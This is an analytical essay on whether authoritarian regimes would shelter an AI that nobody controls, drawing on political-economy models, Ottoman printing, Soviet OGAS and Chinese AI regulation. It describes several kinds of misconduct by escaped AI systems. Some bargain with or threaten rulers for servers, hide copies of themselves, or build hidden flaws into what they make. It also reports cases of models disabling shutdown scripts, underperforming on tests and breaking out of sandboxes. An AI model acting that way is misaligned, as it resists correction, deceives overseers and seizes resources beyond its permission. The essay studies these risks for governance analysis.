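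The calculation assumes that the AI halves the danger, which may be too optimistic. Like the vizier in Egorov and Sonin's model, a self-interested AI might help the ruler against weak enemies but side with strong ones, so its help would be least reliable when he most needed it. On the other hand, the calculation treats every way of losing power as equally bad. A ruler who expects his generals to shoot him might prefer to survive as an AI's puppet. If so, he would accept an even higher risk of losing power to the AI than the calculation implies.

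### Replacing the people a ruler must trust

An AI might appeal to a ruler who fears his own officers, even in peacetime. *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), a report from the research organisation Forethought, notes that even dictators need soldiers to fight, officials to carry out orders and workers to keep the economy going, and that any of these people can refuse. If AI systems and robots could do the same work, engineers could build them to obey one person. Strikes and civil disobedience might then achieve little, and the ruler could replace even the loyal supporters who had helped him.

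Forethought's report is mostly about people using AI to seize power, including in democracies, but the same systems would help a dictator keep it. He might not need to automate his whole army. Forethought notes that coups have succeeded with a few battalions when these could stop other forces from intervening. By the same reasoning, a fairly small automated guard around the palace and the television station might be enough to defeat a coup. Since regime insiders brought down about two-thirds of the leaders in Svolik's data, many dictators might value such a guard more than a new missile.

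The argument depends on AI that is loyal to the ruler, and nobody can guarantee the loyalty of an uncontrolled AI. Forethought does consider *misaligned* AI, whose goals differ from those its developers intended. If the misalignment was hidden, someone might stage a successful coup with the AI and hold power until the AI seized it. Forethought thinks people are less likely to use an AI that is obviously misaligned. That comes close to predicting that rulers would not knowingly trust their safety to an uncontrolled AI, though some might do so by mistake. A ruler who made this mistake would become a host in the full sense only if he found out and left the AI running.

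The argument still holds in a weaker form, because a ruler who fears his generals needs only an AI that won't side with them, even if it isn't devoted to him. An AI has no family ties to the officer corps. If only his protection kept it from being shut down, it would also have a reason to keep him in office. It could read officers' messages and warn him of plots without commanding any soldiers, and he could check some of its warnings through his existing informers.

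If a dictator did knowingly use an uncontrolled AI against his own officers, he would more likely begin by using it as an informer than as an army. An AI army would be far more dangerous to him, since copies of one model could join in a revolt much more easily than soldiers can. Forethought warns that a whole AI workforce could descend from a few compromised systems. With an AI army, the ruler would depend on one unreliable system that held all the weapons instead of on many unreliable people.

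A suspicious ruler would also worry that somebody might control an AI from abroad after all. Forethought discusses AI with secret loyalties, which a foreign adversary could introduce. It adds that researchers have already demonstrated "sleeper agents", models that hide their goals until they can act on them. The ruler might not be able to tell a runaway AI seeking shelter from an American intelligence operation.

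### What Chinese police bought after unrest

There is good evidence that authorities in an authoritarian regime buy more AI when they feel threatened. *AI-tocracy* (Beraja, Kao and colleagues, 2023) studied facial recognition in China by matching data on local unrest with data on AI firms and government purchases. According to ScienceBlog, the study used 9,267 instances of unrest between 2014 and 2020, drawn from a global database of events, and nearly 3 million government contracts from 2013 to 2019. It compared places and periods to test whether unrest led local authorities to buy more of the technology and whether the purchases worked.

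Beraja and colleagues found that local unrest led the authorities to buy more facial-recognition AI, and that the additional AI suppressed later unrest. The industry gained too, and MIT News describes a cycle in which the technology quells dissent and boosts the country's capacity for innovation.

This supports one half of the case for short-term advantage. Officials who face a threat buy technology before it is perfect, and if it works they have good reason to buy more. But facial recognition only matches faces to names. The police own the system and decide what to do with the matches, and the system has no goals that could conflict with theirs. These purchases are therefore weak evidence that a regime would host an AI that nobody can direct.

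The study may even count against hosting. If AI that the police control can already reduce unrest, an uncontrolled AI has less to add, just as the open-weight model in the wartime example removed most of the reason to accept one. The danger from insiders remains, because street cameras do little to expose a conspiracy among generals, who meet regularly as part of their jobs.

### A bargain that neither side could enforce

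In the 2023 interview with Patel, Shulman made the most explicit argument that an AI could strike a deal with a threatened state. He imagines that the United States and its allies lead in AI and that some of their systems have escaped human control. The escaped AIs contact governments that are behind or on bad terms with the rest of the world, such as those of North Korea, China and Russia. They ask for physical resources, such as server farms they would control and workers to build robots. In return, they offer technology that would let the country catch up. Shulman thinks lagging powers might concede a great deal for this, particularly if the great powers already distrust one another too much to be careful with AI.

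Patel objected that no government would be stupid enough to help an AI build robot armies, and hoped that even China or Russia would refuse such a "faustian bargain". Patel added that an AI might get round this by pretending to be a criminal gang that wanted to rent servers. But a government that fell for that wouldn't know what it was hosting. Shulman replied that the AI would have many arguments. It could say that it would give up little by treating its hosts well afterwards, and that if this government refused, another might accept.

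An AI's threat to work for someone else can put strong pressure on a ruler. Suppose that in the wartime example the AI would help the enemy if the ruler refused to host it, and that this would raise his risk of losing power from 40 to 60 per cent. The highest risk worth accepting from the AI would then double, from 25 to 50 per cent. But the AI could use the ruler's servers and still help the enemy, since a promise to work for only one side would be as hard to enforce as any other.

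Shulman also argues that an AI could protect its hosts from rivals who might attack them. By improving its allies' targeting, intelligence and cyberattacks, it could quickly make them too dangerous to attack. It could also threaten individual leaders as well as reward them, if it had hacked enough systems to know where they were. A ruler who gave in to a death threat would still be a host, though through coercion rather than a bargain.

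Shulman cites the Spanish conquest of the Aztec empire as a precedent. The Spaniards were few but had better weapons, and local groups that resented Aztec power joined them and did most of the fighting. The conquerors later subjugated those allies too. The episode shows that people under a hated power may side with a dangerous newcomer. But today's rulers know how the conquest ended, a warning the Spaniards' allies did not have.

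The usual reply to arguments like Shulman's is that nobody could enforce the deal. In *War as a Commitment Problem*, Powell (2006) explains why rising and declining states can fail to reach a peaceful agreement even when both would gain from one. The rising state may promise to treat its rival well later, but once it is strong enough, it will have little reason to keep the promise. If power is shifting quickly, the declining state can't believe the promise and may attack while it still has the advantage.

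A ruler dealing with an AI would be in the declining state's position. At the start he controls the chips, the power station and the soldiers who guard them. Every server farm he builds for the AI makes it less dependent on him, so he has a reason to refuse the deal, or to take the first delivery of technology and then cut the power. An AI that expected this would try to put copies of itself somewhere safe as early as possible, which would confirm the ruler's suspicions.

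Shulman concedes that there would be "trust issues" but suggests that the AI could begin with things whose benefits are immediate and verifiable. The two sides could then trade in instalments. The AI might hand over some stolen money in return for a month of electricity, and either side could stop if the other cheated. This would work fairly well for cash, which a ruler can count. It would work much worse for an air-defence system that the AI had designed, because Shulman also expects hostile AIs to build hidden weaknesses into what they make. It also wouldn't work well for warnings of a coup, since an AI that wanted to be indispensable could invent the plot.

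Instalments also fail when one side's gains accumulate. A ruler spends the money, while the AI keeps the servers and can use them to get more. At some point the next instalment would give the AI enough power to stop cooperating, and the ruler might not know when he had reached that point. A careful government would have to set a limit on chips and network access at the beginning and keep to it, even when the AI offered something very valuable for a little more.

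All of this gives a secure ruler a good reason to refuse, but the reason is much weaker for a ruler who expects to be dead within months. The part of the deal he can't enforce lies mostly in a future he doesn't expect to see, so he doesn't need the AI to keep its promises for next year if what it delivers this month might save him.

The AI would have its own reasons to hesitate over a ruler who is close to losing power. His successor may want to switch it off or sell it back to its developers, and his data centres may be within range of enemy missiles. If the AI could choose, it would probably prefer a stable state with plenty of chips, but such a state needs its help least and can best afford to build its own AI.

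## The case that regimes refuse some technologies and adopt others

Ottoman sultans armed their infantry with guns within a few decades of encountering them, but they did not approve printing in Ottoman Turkish until almost three centuries after Gutenberg. Some economists and political scientists explain such cases by arguing that rulers block technologies that would weaken their hold on power and adopt those that would strengthen it. If they are right, whether an authoritarian regime would host an AI it cannot control depends largely on what the AI would do and whose position it would undermine.

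### When rulers block a technology

A new technology usually makes a country richer and gives its ruler more to tax, so it is puzzling that rulers ever block one. In *Economic Backwardness in Political Perspective*, Acemoglu and Robinson (2006) argue that the fear of losing power matters more than the common explanation, which is that people who would lose money persuade the government to stop the technology. A group that keeps its power can use it to claim a share of the gains. British landowners let industrialisation go ahead although it lowered the value of their land, because they stayed in control of politics. But nobody can credibly promise to compensate a ruling group after it has lost power, and a ruler bargaining with an AI would face the same difficulty. Acemoglu and Robinson call the resulting reluctance the "political replacement effect".

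In their model, a ruler chooses whether to adopt a technology that multiplies output by α, and citizens then decide whether to replace him. Citizens have more reason to replace a ruler who blocked the technology, because his successor would introduce it. But adoption also causes upheaval, which reduces the ruler's advantage over challengers. His advantage is μ if he adopts and γμ if he blocks, where γ is at least 1. His chance of keeping power is ½ + μ if he adopts and ½ + γμ − (α − 1) if he blocks, with both limited to between 0 and 1. Since he also gains from the higher output, he adopts when α(½ + μ) is at least ½ + γμ − (α − 1).

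The figures below are invented. The technology raises output by 20 per cent (α = 1.2), and a ruler who blocks it has three times the advantage of one who adopts it (γ = 3). The value of each choice is output multiplied by the ruler's chance of keeping power.

| Ruler's position | Keeps power if he adopts | Keeps power if he blocks | Value of adopting | Value of blocking | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
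| No advantage (μ = 0) | 50% | 30% | 0.60 | 0.30 | Adopt |
| Some advantage (μ = 0.2) | 70% | 90% | 0.84 | 0.90 | Block |
| Entrenched (μ = 0.5) | 100% | 100% | 1.20 | 1.00 | Adopt |
| Some advantage, with a foreign threat | 42% | 45% | 0.50 | 0.45 | Adopt |

The weakest ruler adopts the technology because his people would probably throw him out otherwise, and the entrenched ruler adopts it because he can survive the upheaval. Only the ruler in between blocks it. In the last row, he also faces a foreign enemy that would overthrow him half the time if he blocked the technology but only 40 per cent of the time if he adopted it, since a country that produces more is harder to conquer. He now adopts it, because the extra output makes up for a slightly lower chance of keeping power.

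Acemoglu and Robinson also find that rulers are more likely to block a new technology when holding power brings them a large income that does not depend on it, such as rents from land or natural resources. Many current dictators get much of their income from oil or minerals, so by this reasoning they should be more cautious.

Nineteenth-century Russia is their clearest case. Under Nicholas I, between 1825 and 1855, the country built one railway line, because the government feared that industry would gather revolutionary workers in the cities and that railways would let them move around. Emperor Francis I of Austria likewise refused a steam railway "lest revolution might come into the country". Russia's defeat in the Crimean War convinced Nicholas's successor, Alexander II, that backwardness left the country open to attack, and he began building railways on a large scale. Industrialisation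 did bring the unrest the government had feared, which culminated in the revolution of 1905.

Japan's leaders managed the risk better. After an American fleet arrived in Tokyo Bay in 1853, they moved quickly to industrialise, but they also strengthened the central state and left much of industry to a few wealthy families close to the government.

Acemoglu and Robinson call these interpretations speculative, and the theory is easy to fit to a case after the fact. Anyone who knows that a ruler blocked railways, for example, can conclude that he was moderately secure. The Crimean War is also an imperfect test, because defeat probably weakened the tsar at home as well as alerting him to foreign danger, and in the model either change could have led him to adopt railways.

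In *Technological Change and the International System*, Milner and Solstad studied the adoption of twenty important technologies, including railways, telephones and tractors, in nearly 160 countries over two centuries. Countries adopted technology faster when power was spread more evenly among states. They argue that an even spread makes challenges from abroad more likely, which gives governments more reason to override domestic groups that oppose a technology. But they set out to explain worldwide waves of adoption, so their results can't show whether a particular frightened dictator would accept a technology he distrusted.

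They also note that when power is concentrated, the leading states can cooperate to keep a technology from everyone else, as the United States and the Soviet Union did with nuclear technology. The United States and China might have a similar interest in stopping an escaped AI from finding a host.

Acemoglu and Robinson were explaining factories and railways, so applying their theory to hosting an AI is an inference. Their theory agrees with the case for short-term advantage about foreign threats but not about secure rulers. In their model, an entrenched ruler adopts new technology, whereas a ruler who faces no pressing threat and weighs the danger from the AI itself has good reason to refuse it.

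Railways helped the tsar's human opponents, and a ruler with loyal officers and plenty of informers can hope to deal with such people. An uncontrolled AI might itself become the opponent. An entrenched ruler's power is mostly power over people, so it may give him little protection against an AI. His willingness to adopt railways is therefore weak evidence about whether he would host an uncontrolled AI.

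### Guns and printing in the Ottoman Empire

*The Political Economy of Mass Printing* (Coşgel, Miceli and Rubin, 2010) compares the Ottoman response to firearms and the printing press. The Ottomans encountered firearms in the 1380s, and by the mid-sixteenth century most of the Janissaries, the sultan's standing infantry, carried them. Gutenberg introduced his press around 1450, but the Ottoman regime did not approve a press for Ottoman Turkish, then written in Arabic characters, until 1726. That press published its first book in 1729.

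Coşgel and colleagues explain the difference by how the sultan raised taxes. People pay more readily when they think a ruler has a right to rule, or when they fear his soldiers. Religious scholars used sermons and legal opinions to persuade people of the sultan's right to rule, and their authority rested on teaching texts in person. Printed books would have let people learn without the scholars, which would have weakened that authority and reduced the sultan's revenue. Guns increased his revenue by helping him conquer territory and by strengthening the soldiers who collected many of his taxes. But he was slower to give guns to the provincial cavalry, partly because the central government wanted to control the spread of weapons in the countryside.

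The comparison suggests that the sultans were not simply conservative. They restricted printing in Arabic characters within the empire but did not keep out the press itself. Jewish immigrants set one up in Istanbul in 1493 and printed in Hebrew characters, and Armenians opened their own in the 1560s. In 1588 the sultan let two Italian merchants import books. Coşgel and colleagues point out that officials could police a typeface more easily than a list of titles.

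Historians disagree about whether the sultans restricted printing at all. According to a familiar story, Bayezid II banned it in 1485 and his son renewed the ban in 1515 on pain of death. Nobody has produced the edict, and a Turkish scholar objected as early as 1916 that the archives held no edicts from before 1553. *Did Ottoman Sultans Ban Print?* (Schwartz, 2017) traces the story to a rumour in early modern Europe. Schwartz argues, in an abstract reproduced in Marginal Revolution's *Did Ottoman Sultans ban print?* (2023), that the surviving sources don't support a ban, and that scholars ask why the Ottomans did not print only because they take Europe's experience as the norm.

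Coşgel and colleagues accept that the edict is doubtful but still think a severe restriction existed. Their best evidence is the permission of 1726, which promised that printing would be "unveiled like a bride" and not hidden again. That wording suggests an earlier obstacle. But if Schwartz is right, low demand may have delayed printing more than a ruler's fears did, and the case loses its example of refusal. The sultans' eagerness for guns would remain as an example of adoption, but the argument from short-term advantage can explain it just as well.

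If there was a restriction, the reasons it ended are as relevant to AI as the reasons it began. By the eighteenth century, corruption and a closed elite had damaged the religious establishment's standing, while local notables had become more useful to the sultan. Coşgel, Miceli and Rubin (2011) argue more generally in *Political Legitimacy and Technology Adoption* that a ruler accepts a technology he once blocked when he finds new sources of legitimacy that it does not harm. A dictator might likewise refuse an AI because it would undermine the officials he depends on, then stop protecting them once he depended on them less.

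### The Soviet network that officials resisted

Coşgel and colleagues treat the ruler as the decision-maker, but in the Soviet Union, leaders showed interest in a technology that other parts of the state resisted. The All-State Automated System, or OGAS, was a 1960s plan to manage the whole planned economy through a national computer network. The network would have carried information from workplaces across the country to a central command in Moscow, which might make it sound ideal for a dictator.

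Anatoly Kitov, a colonel and computing specialist, had earlier suggested a network of underground military computer centres that would work on economic problems in peacetime. According to Gerovitch's *Computer Networks in the Soviet Union*, the military disliked the idea because it did not want to combine military and civilian work at its facilities. Viktor Glushkov, who directed an institute of cybernetics in Kyiv, then took up the cause.

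Glushkov's chance came in the late 1960s, when Soviet leaders learned about ARPANET, the American network that preceded the internet. TheArticle's *The Soviet Internet that never was* reports that the leaders welcomed proposals, but that the ministries opposed his plan, as did the statistical administration and the state planning committee, which both feared losing influence. *InterNyet* (Gerovitch, 2008) traces such proposals through a "maze" of party and government agencies, which debated and revised them.

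Benjamin Peters, who wrote a history of the project, blames its failure on competition among self-interested institutions. In *Questions for Ben Peters*, an interview by Gershon, he rejects censorship, technological backwardness and an inefficient hierarchy as explanations. He thinks outsiders have misunderstood the Soviet state, which in practice was a collection of competing fiefdoms rather than a well-regulated hierarchy. The Americans had state funding and researchers who cooperated. In *How Not to Network a Nation*, e-flux's extract from his book, he also insists that the failure was not inevitable.

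OGAS is a problem for any theory that treats a regime as a single decision-maker. American progress made Soviet leaders more receptive, as Acemoglu and Robinson would expect, but that wasn't enough to get the network built. A technology can strengthen the centre and still fail because it threatens the people who would have to install it. Officials who feared that an uncontrolled AI would take over their work, or check the figures they reported to their superiors, could withhold data and delay its access to machines.

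An AI would probably be harder to stop than OGAS, however, because it could start in one data centre, whereas a national network needed ministries across the economy to cooperate. The generals who turned down Kitov were willing to use computers but not to share them. In a state divided into rival agencies, an intelligence agency might shelter an AI without telling the others, to gain an advantage over them. It would then be unclear whether the state was a host, since only part of it would know about the AI.

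### How authoritarian states let in the internet

The internet is a closer comparison than railways or printing, because it came from abroad and brought both commercial benefits and political risks. Milner (2006), in *The Digital Divide*, used data from about 190 countries between 1991 and 2001 to test whether regime type affected how quickly the internet spread. She measured both internet users and hosts, the computers connected to the network. In her data for 2000, democracies had a larger average share of people online than non-democracies at every level of income.

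| Countries | Democracies | Autocracies |
|---|---|---|
| All | 12% | 2% |
| Low income | 0.5% | 0.3% |
| Middle income | 6% | 2% |
| High income | nearly 30% | 17% |

Milner counted a country as democratic if it scored 6 or more on a scale from −10 to 10, so the "autocracy" column includes some half-democratic governments.

Averages like these could reflect other differences between countries, so Milner also compared each country with itself over time. She controlled for factors such as income, population and urbanisation, and in some versions for telephone lines and the spread of the internet elsewhere. A rise of one point on the democracy scale was associated with about 3 per cent more internet users, and the result for hosts was similar. Compounded over ten points, that would be about a third more users. The pattern held with two other measures of democracy.

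Milner argues that autocrats have more means to slow the internet's spread and a stronger motive to do so, because the internet gives people uncensored information and helps them organise. The methods she lists include firewalls, police surveillance, high prices and closed national networks. Cuba mostly limited access to approved institutions, and Jordan kept prices so high that fewer than 30,000 people were online around 2000.

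Other researchers doubt that the internet threatened these governments much. Milner quotes Kalathil and Boas, who studied eight authoritarian governments in 2003 and concluded that such regimes could guide the internet's development to serve their own goals and might even extend their reach through it. In their view, a dictator who could shape the internet had little need to keep it out.

The two findings can be reconciled because Milner measured how many people were online, while Kalathil and Boas looked at what governments did with the network. A regime can admit the internet slowly and also control it well. Control may even have caused some of the slowness, because people have less reason to pay for a network when the government has removed much of what they want from it. Milner cites tests that found China blocking nearly 19,000 of about 200,000 websites. Her data stop in 2001, too early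 to show whether autocracies caught up as their filters improved.

The internet is therefore fairly good evidence that authoritarian governments prefer to restrict a risky technology if they can get most of its benefits that way. It is much weaker evidence about an AI that ignores restrictions, because the internet does not itself act to evade filters.

### Using an AI abroad while excluding it at home

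An uncontrolled AI could break into foreign networks, much as guns helped the sultan take foreign territory, and it could also inform and persuade a regime's own people, as printed books might have done. A regime that followed the pattern of these cases would want the first ability and fear the second, so it might let the AI operate against other countries while keeping it off domestic networks.

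Governments have resisted some technologies and adopted others. A historian quoted by Acemoglu and Robinson says the Prussian state of the early nineteenth century distrusted railways and discouraged many kinds of industry, but welcomed development with military uses. Most North Koreans cannot reach foreign networks, but the state sends hackers into them.

The Ottoman division, if it existed, worked because of metal type. A printer who owned only Hebrew type couldn't produce a pamphlet in Arabic characters, and an inspector could see which type was in the workshop. No such physical barrier separates an AI's uses. The skills it uses to break into a foreign ministry's computers would also get it into those of the ruler's own ministries, and a model that can write propaganda aimed at foreigners can also write propaganda aimed at his subjects.

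The regime would have to separate networks instead. It could connect the AI's data centre to foreign networks but not to domestic ones. But as long as anyone else in the country had a foreign connection, the AI could go out through the permitted cable and return through a trading company's server or an official's phone. Running the AI on rented machines abroad would separate it further from the ministries, but the ruler could then no longer threaten to switch it off and could offer it little protection.

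A regime can control internet traffic more easily when it has few connections to the outside. Milner notes that in the late 1990s Saudi Arabia, the United Arab Emirates and Yemen could monitor their few links to the global internet with a firewall. China had so much traffic that it would have needed thousands of filtering computers, so it made internet providers do the filtering instead. A regime with very few links would have the best chance of keeping an AI out of its domestic systems, but it would often be poor or isolated, with few chips to attract the AI.

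Censorship has always leaked, and regimes have survived because a censor only needs to deter most people. The determined users who find a way round the firewall are too few to bring down the government. But a single copy of an AI that gets through might be enough to cause serious trouble, and it could make more copies on the other side. A barrier that is adequate for censorship could therefore be useless for containing an AI.

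Even completely separating the networks would not stop the AI from influencing the people who read its reports. An AI that worked only on foreign intelligence would still shape what the ruler believed about his enemies and about any of his own officials who dealt with them. Excluding the AI from public debate would not protect the small group whose opinions matter most in a dictatorship from its influence.

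If the regime can't divide the AI, it has to take it whole or refuse it, and it won't necessarily refuse. Coşgel and colleagues' model of printing can show why. Let θ measure how productive the permitted uses of a technology are, with θ = 1 if the ruler does without it, and let g measure how fast wider use erodes his legitimacy. His revenue, relative to doing without the technology, is θ × e^(−g(θ − 1)). If he can choose how much use to permit, and the best level lies between no use and full use, he chooses θ = 1/g.

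Suppose, with invented numbers, that unrestricted use means θ = 3. The table gives the change in revenue compared with doing without the technology.

| Damage to legitimacy | Best restricted use | Unrestricted use | Choice if the ruler cannot restrict it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moderate (g = 0.5) | +21% | +10% | Accept |
| Greater (g = 0.7) | +6% | −26% | Refuse |

Both rulers would prefer a restricted version. If they cannot have one, the first accepts the unrestricted technology and the second refuses it. With these numbers, the dividing line is at a g of about 0.55. Two governments that both allow a restricted internet could therefore respond in opposite ways to an AI they could not restrict, and outsiders could not predict their responses from their internet policy alone.

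The model leaves out the chance that the AI takes power itself, which would lead more rulers to refuse it. It also includes only one technology, although a regime could choose among several. *Nobel Lecture* (Acemoglu, 2025) presents a framework in which societies choose among technologies as well as how to distribute what a given one produces. For a regime considering an uncontrolled AI, the obvious alternative is a weaker AI that it commands, which it could use against foreign networks and keep off domestic ones. The uncontrolled AI would have to be enough better to make up for all the uses the regime wanted to forbid but couldn't.

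## China: strict rules on AI speech, and what they imply for AI agents

China matters more to this question than most authoritarian regimes because it has far more chips and engineers to offer an uncontrolled AI. Companies there cannot offer the public a chatbot until officials have reviewed it. China's binding rules on AI mostly concern what people see and read, although Tegmark treated the country's AI regulations as a sign that the Party feared losing control to a superintelligence. The documents that deal with AI agents and loss of control are newer, and most are guidance.

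### What a public chatbot may say

The main content rules are the Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services, which took effect in August 2023. They require providers to uphold "core socialist values", the Party's official list of national virtues, and forbid output that incites people to subvert state power or split the country. A company whose service could sway public opinion must pass a security assessment and register before launch. The internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), can have a foreign service blocked if it breaks the rules.

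Since November 2025, these reviews have used a national standard, GB/T 45654-2025. It lists 31 risks, from inciting subversion to discrimination and the theft of trade secrets, and companies test for them with large banks of questions.

| What the company tests | Smallest permitted question bank | Result required |
|---|---|---|
| Whether the model's answers are acceptable | 2,000 questions | At least 90% acceptable |
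| Questions the model should refuse | 500 questions | Refuses at least 95% |
| Questions the model should answer | 500 questions | Refuses no more than 5% |

The last requirement stops a company from passing with a chatbot that refuses everything. Many of the questions in that bank concern China's political system, history and ethnic groups, so the chatbot has to give acceptable answers on these subjects.

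In *Political censorship in large language models originating from China* (2026), Jennifer Pan and Xu Xu put 145 questions about Chinese politics to Chinese and American models. DeepSeek refused 36 per cent of them and Baidu's Ernie Bot 32 per cent, while OpenAI's GPT models and Meta's Llama refused fewer than 3 per cent. When the Chinese models answered, their replies tended to be shorter and less accurate. Some of the difference may come from training on an already censored Chinese internet, so the study doesn't isolate the effect of China's rules on AI speech.

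The required results suit speech much better than they would suit an agent. A censor can tolerate a chatbot that answers one forbidden question in twenty, because few people will have seen the answer by the time he corrects it the next week. If an agent had a 95 per cent chance of obeying each order to stop, independently of the others, and received 50 such orders in a year, the chance that it obeyed all of them would be 0.95^50, or about 8 per cent. Moonshot has to follow the content rules when it offers Kimi to the Chinese public, but those rules did not keep K3 off GitHub during a test.

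### An agent that the public never meets

The Interim Measures exempt companies, universities, research institutes and other organisations that develop or use generative AI without offering it to the public in mainland China. A state laboratory could therefore keep an agent for its own use without registering it or having its answers about Tiananmen Square checked.

An exemption like this makes sense if the government's main worry is what citizens read. The Party has long circulated frank internal reports among officials while keeping them from the public. Even a very strict censor might likewise accept an AI whose forbidden opinions reached only a few cleared engineers.

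This weakens the argument that China's censorship rules would lead it to refuse an uncontrolled AI, but it does not show that China would accept one. Laws on cybersecurity and state secrets still apply inside the laboratory, and its superiors may also have strict unpublished rules. But a laboratory with no product to launch avoids the main point of enforcement, which is the review a company must pass before launching a product. The refusal rates in the table matter because of that review. They are not law in themselves, since the "T" in GB/T marks a recommended standard.

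Some of the agents most likely to slip out of control would fall under the exemption. *China spy chief points at US AI models in cyber threat warning* (Martin, 2026) recalls leaked technical documents that appeared to describe a state-backed Chinese platform for rehearsing cyberattacks on neighbouring countries' critical infrastructure, and potentially for training AI to help with them. OpenAI's agents were also training for hacking when they left their test environment. If something similar happened on such a Chinese platform, the first to notice would be military or intelligence staff with a reason to keep the agent's skills, and the content rules would give no outside official a reason to inspect the platform.

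### OpenClaw on state computers

China's response to OpenClaw gives a better idea of how the country treats autonomous AI. OpenClaw is a free program that connects a language model to a computer's files, browser and command line, so the model can act as an agent. In March 2026 the authorities issued notices against its use on state computers. Around the same time, some local governments, including Shenzhen's Longgang district and a high-tech zone in Wuxi, offered subsidies to people who built businesses on it.

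The disagreement may be smaller than it looks. A safety guide from the Chinese industry alliance AIIA (2026) describes trials of OpenClaw in finance, manufacturing and government, in which organisations ran the agent on their own machines, cut those machines off from outside networks and gave it as few permissions as possible. So parts of the state did want agents, if they could keep them in a closed system. Rulers took a similar approach to printing and the internet, trying to keep the benefits and restrict the rest.

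Officials mostly feared that somebody else would control OpenClaw. In September 2026 State Security Minister Chen Yixin wrote that open-source agents of this kind had two structural problems, according to JRJ's *中国国家安全部部长：人工智能发展带来六大风险挑战* (2026), a reprint of part of his article. Outsiders could take over a device's administrator rights, and sensitive information could leak. The notices are weak evidence of how officials would treat an AI that nobody controls, because an official worried only about foreign spies would have the same reasons to ban OpenClaw from his office, and he could delete it whenever he liked.

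The local subsidies are perhaps more informative. Chinese districts compete for investment, and several subsidized a powerful new agent while other parts of the state were still warning against it. A runaway AI that posed as an ordinary start-up, with a plan for local jobs and a need for servers, might get them from a district that didn't know what it was hosting. Beijing would then have to decide what to do about an agent already running in China.

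### The guidelines on agents and the rules on humanlike AI

In May 2026 the CAC and other bodies issued guidelines specifically on agents. The Straits Times reports that developers must get better at detecting, intervening in, blocking and recovering from improper behaviour by an agent. The guidelines list "operational loss of control" as a security risk, alongside poisoned data and manipulated algorithms. Under the guidelines, users should keep the final say over an agent's autonomous decisions.

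These guidelines are about control of machines and are probably the closest thing in Chinese policy to a rule against running an uncontrolled AI. An agent that overrode its users could not comply. However, the guidelines are meant for commercial products whose developers can still repair them. Their official title covers both the regulated use of agents and their "innovative development", and *People's Daily*, the Party's newspaper, presents the guidelines as giving the industry a predictable policy environment.

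China's July 2026 rules on humanlike AI cover services that imitate a human personality and offer users emotional companionship. They mainly address dependence, manipulation and the protection of children. An AI that wanted protection might well try to win over the engineers who guarded it, but these rules would do little to stop it because those engineers would not be customers of a public service.

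### Loss of control in the safety frameworks

The clearest Chinese warnings about AI escaping human control are in a series of documents by National Technical Committee 260 (TC260), which writes China's cybersecurity standards. TC260 released the first in September 2024, and SESEC's *AI Safety Governance Framework Version 1.0* (2024) reproduces the official English text. TC260 thought it possible that a future AI would obtain outside resources, copy itself, become self-aware and seek power, and so compete with humans for control. This was one distant scenario, and the rest of the document dealt with matters such as deepfakes, faulty chips and job losses. Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks* describes that version as more like a "declaration" of goals and principles.

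The 2025 version added the possibility that an AI's intelligence could leap suddenly before it began gathering resources, and made "trusted application, preventing loss of control" a principle of governance. Wang Yingchun, a researcher at the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory, told China Daily the change was a "major leap" because the aim was now to keep technology under human control as well as to prevent particular risks. Sheehan and Singer (2025), in *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them*, read the document as a guide to what technical experts and policy advisers in China think, and found growing concern about loss of control and the abuse of open-source models.

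Not all advisers considered loss of control urgent. Concordia AI, a Beijing organisation that works on AI safety, reports in *AI Safety in China #24* that a major state-affiliated think tank accepted that general AI might escape control but ranked the risk as a medium-to-low priority because it seemed unlikely in the near term. In ChinaTalk's *Xi-Trump to talk AI Safety, Huh?*, a discussion from around the time of the May 2026 summit, one speaker said that Beijing had put AI safety up for discussion but had not decided what it thought about it.

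TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026), released in September, treats loss of control much less like science fiction. A section on models that depart from expectations warns that a model may take system permissions and outside resources without authorisation, deceive its evaluators, hide its real abilities and refuse instructions. A box gives examples from the industry. Some models changed or disabled the shutdown script when ordered to shut down, and others deliberately did worse once they recognised a test. Another model broke out of an isolated environment to improve its score and intruded into real external systems. TC260 names no company, but the last example fits what OpenAI's agents did to Hugging Face.

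TC260 concludes that such behaviour makes it harder to know whether people can control a model, interrupt it or trust its test results. It also notes that AI has begun to improve itself, and asks whether the speed and direction of progress could exceed what humans can foresee and control. The Chinese government's expert advisers clearly understand what an uncontrolled AI is, so Chinese leaders who sheltered one would find it hard to claim they had not been warned.

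The framework is guidance, not law, as Martin points out, so it does not bind officials to avoid the risk, even if they understand it. TC260 also calls promoting innovation the "first priority", in the same sentence that makes preventing risks the starting point and ultimate purpose of governance. Officials could therefore cite that sentence to justify either switching off a valuable but disobedient agent or keeping it.

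Binding law has moved more slowly. A recent revision of the Cybersecurity Law mentions AI but creates no new obligations for developers, according to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #23*. But Chinese guidance can gain force over time. TC260 published the refusal rates for chatbots as a technical document in early 2024, and reviewers were using them well before they became a national standard. The agent guidance could do the same, though it would again have the most force over companies that need permission to launch.

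Some evidence also suggests that safety work has progressed unevenly. Concordia AI, which runs a platform that tests frontier models, reported in May 2026 that safeguards against misuse were improving while safety against loss of control had stagnated, according to the headlines in its *AI Safety in China*. A state used to policing speech already knows how to regulate misuse, because teaching a model to refuse a request for a bomb recipe is similar to teaching it to refuse a question about a banned book. Neither kind of training makes the model more likely to accept a shutdown.

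### The dangers in Chen Yixin's article

Chen's warning that AI could threaten the Party's grip on power has a narrower meaning in the Chinese text than in international press reports, which made it sound like good evidence that China would refuse to host an AI it cannot control. Caixin's *国安部长陈一新撰文谈人工智能治理* (2026) identifies the source as an article under Chen's name, published on 13 September in the CAC's journal, *China Cyberspace*. Chen lists six dangers, the first to political security.

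In that passage, "hostile forces" and people with ulterior motives use deepfakes, AI-written posts and automated accounts to invent political rumours and stir up hostility, at low cost and in bulk. The passage describes their campaign of opinion and "cognitive" warfare as the direct threat to political, institutional and ideological security. Martin's English summary presents the technology itself as the threat, whereas in the Chinese sentence the threat comes from people who misuse it.

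The other dangers, as JRJ reprints them, also come mainly from people, states or faulty systems:

- **Cyberattacks.** Chen names Anthropic's Claude Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber as signs that some countries and organisations can now find software flaws in bulk and complete complex attacks.
- **Espionage.** Foreign agencies use AI to collect secrets, and careless Chinese users send sensitive data abroad. Chen's complaint about the lobster comes here.
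- **Technological monopoly.** Unnamed countries use export controls and closed systems to hold others back.
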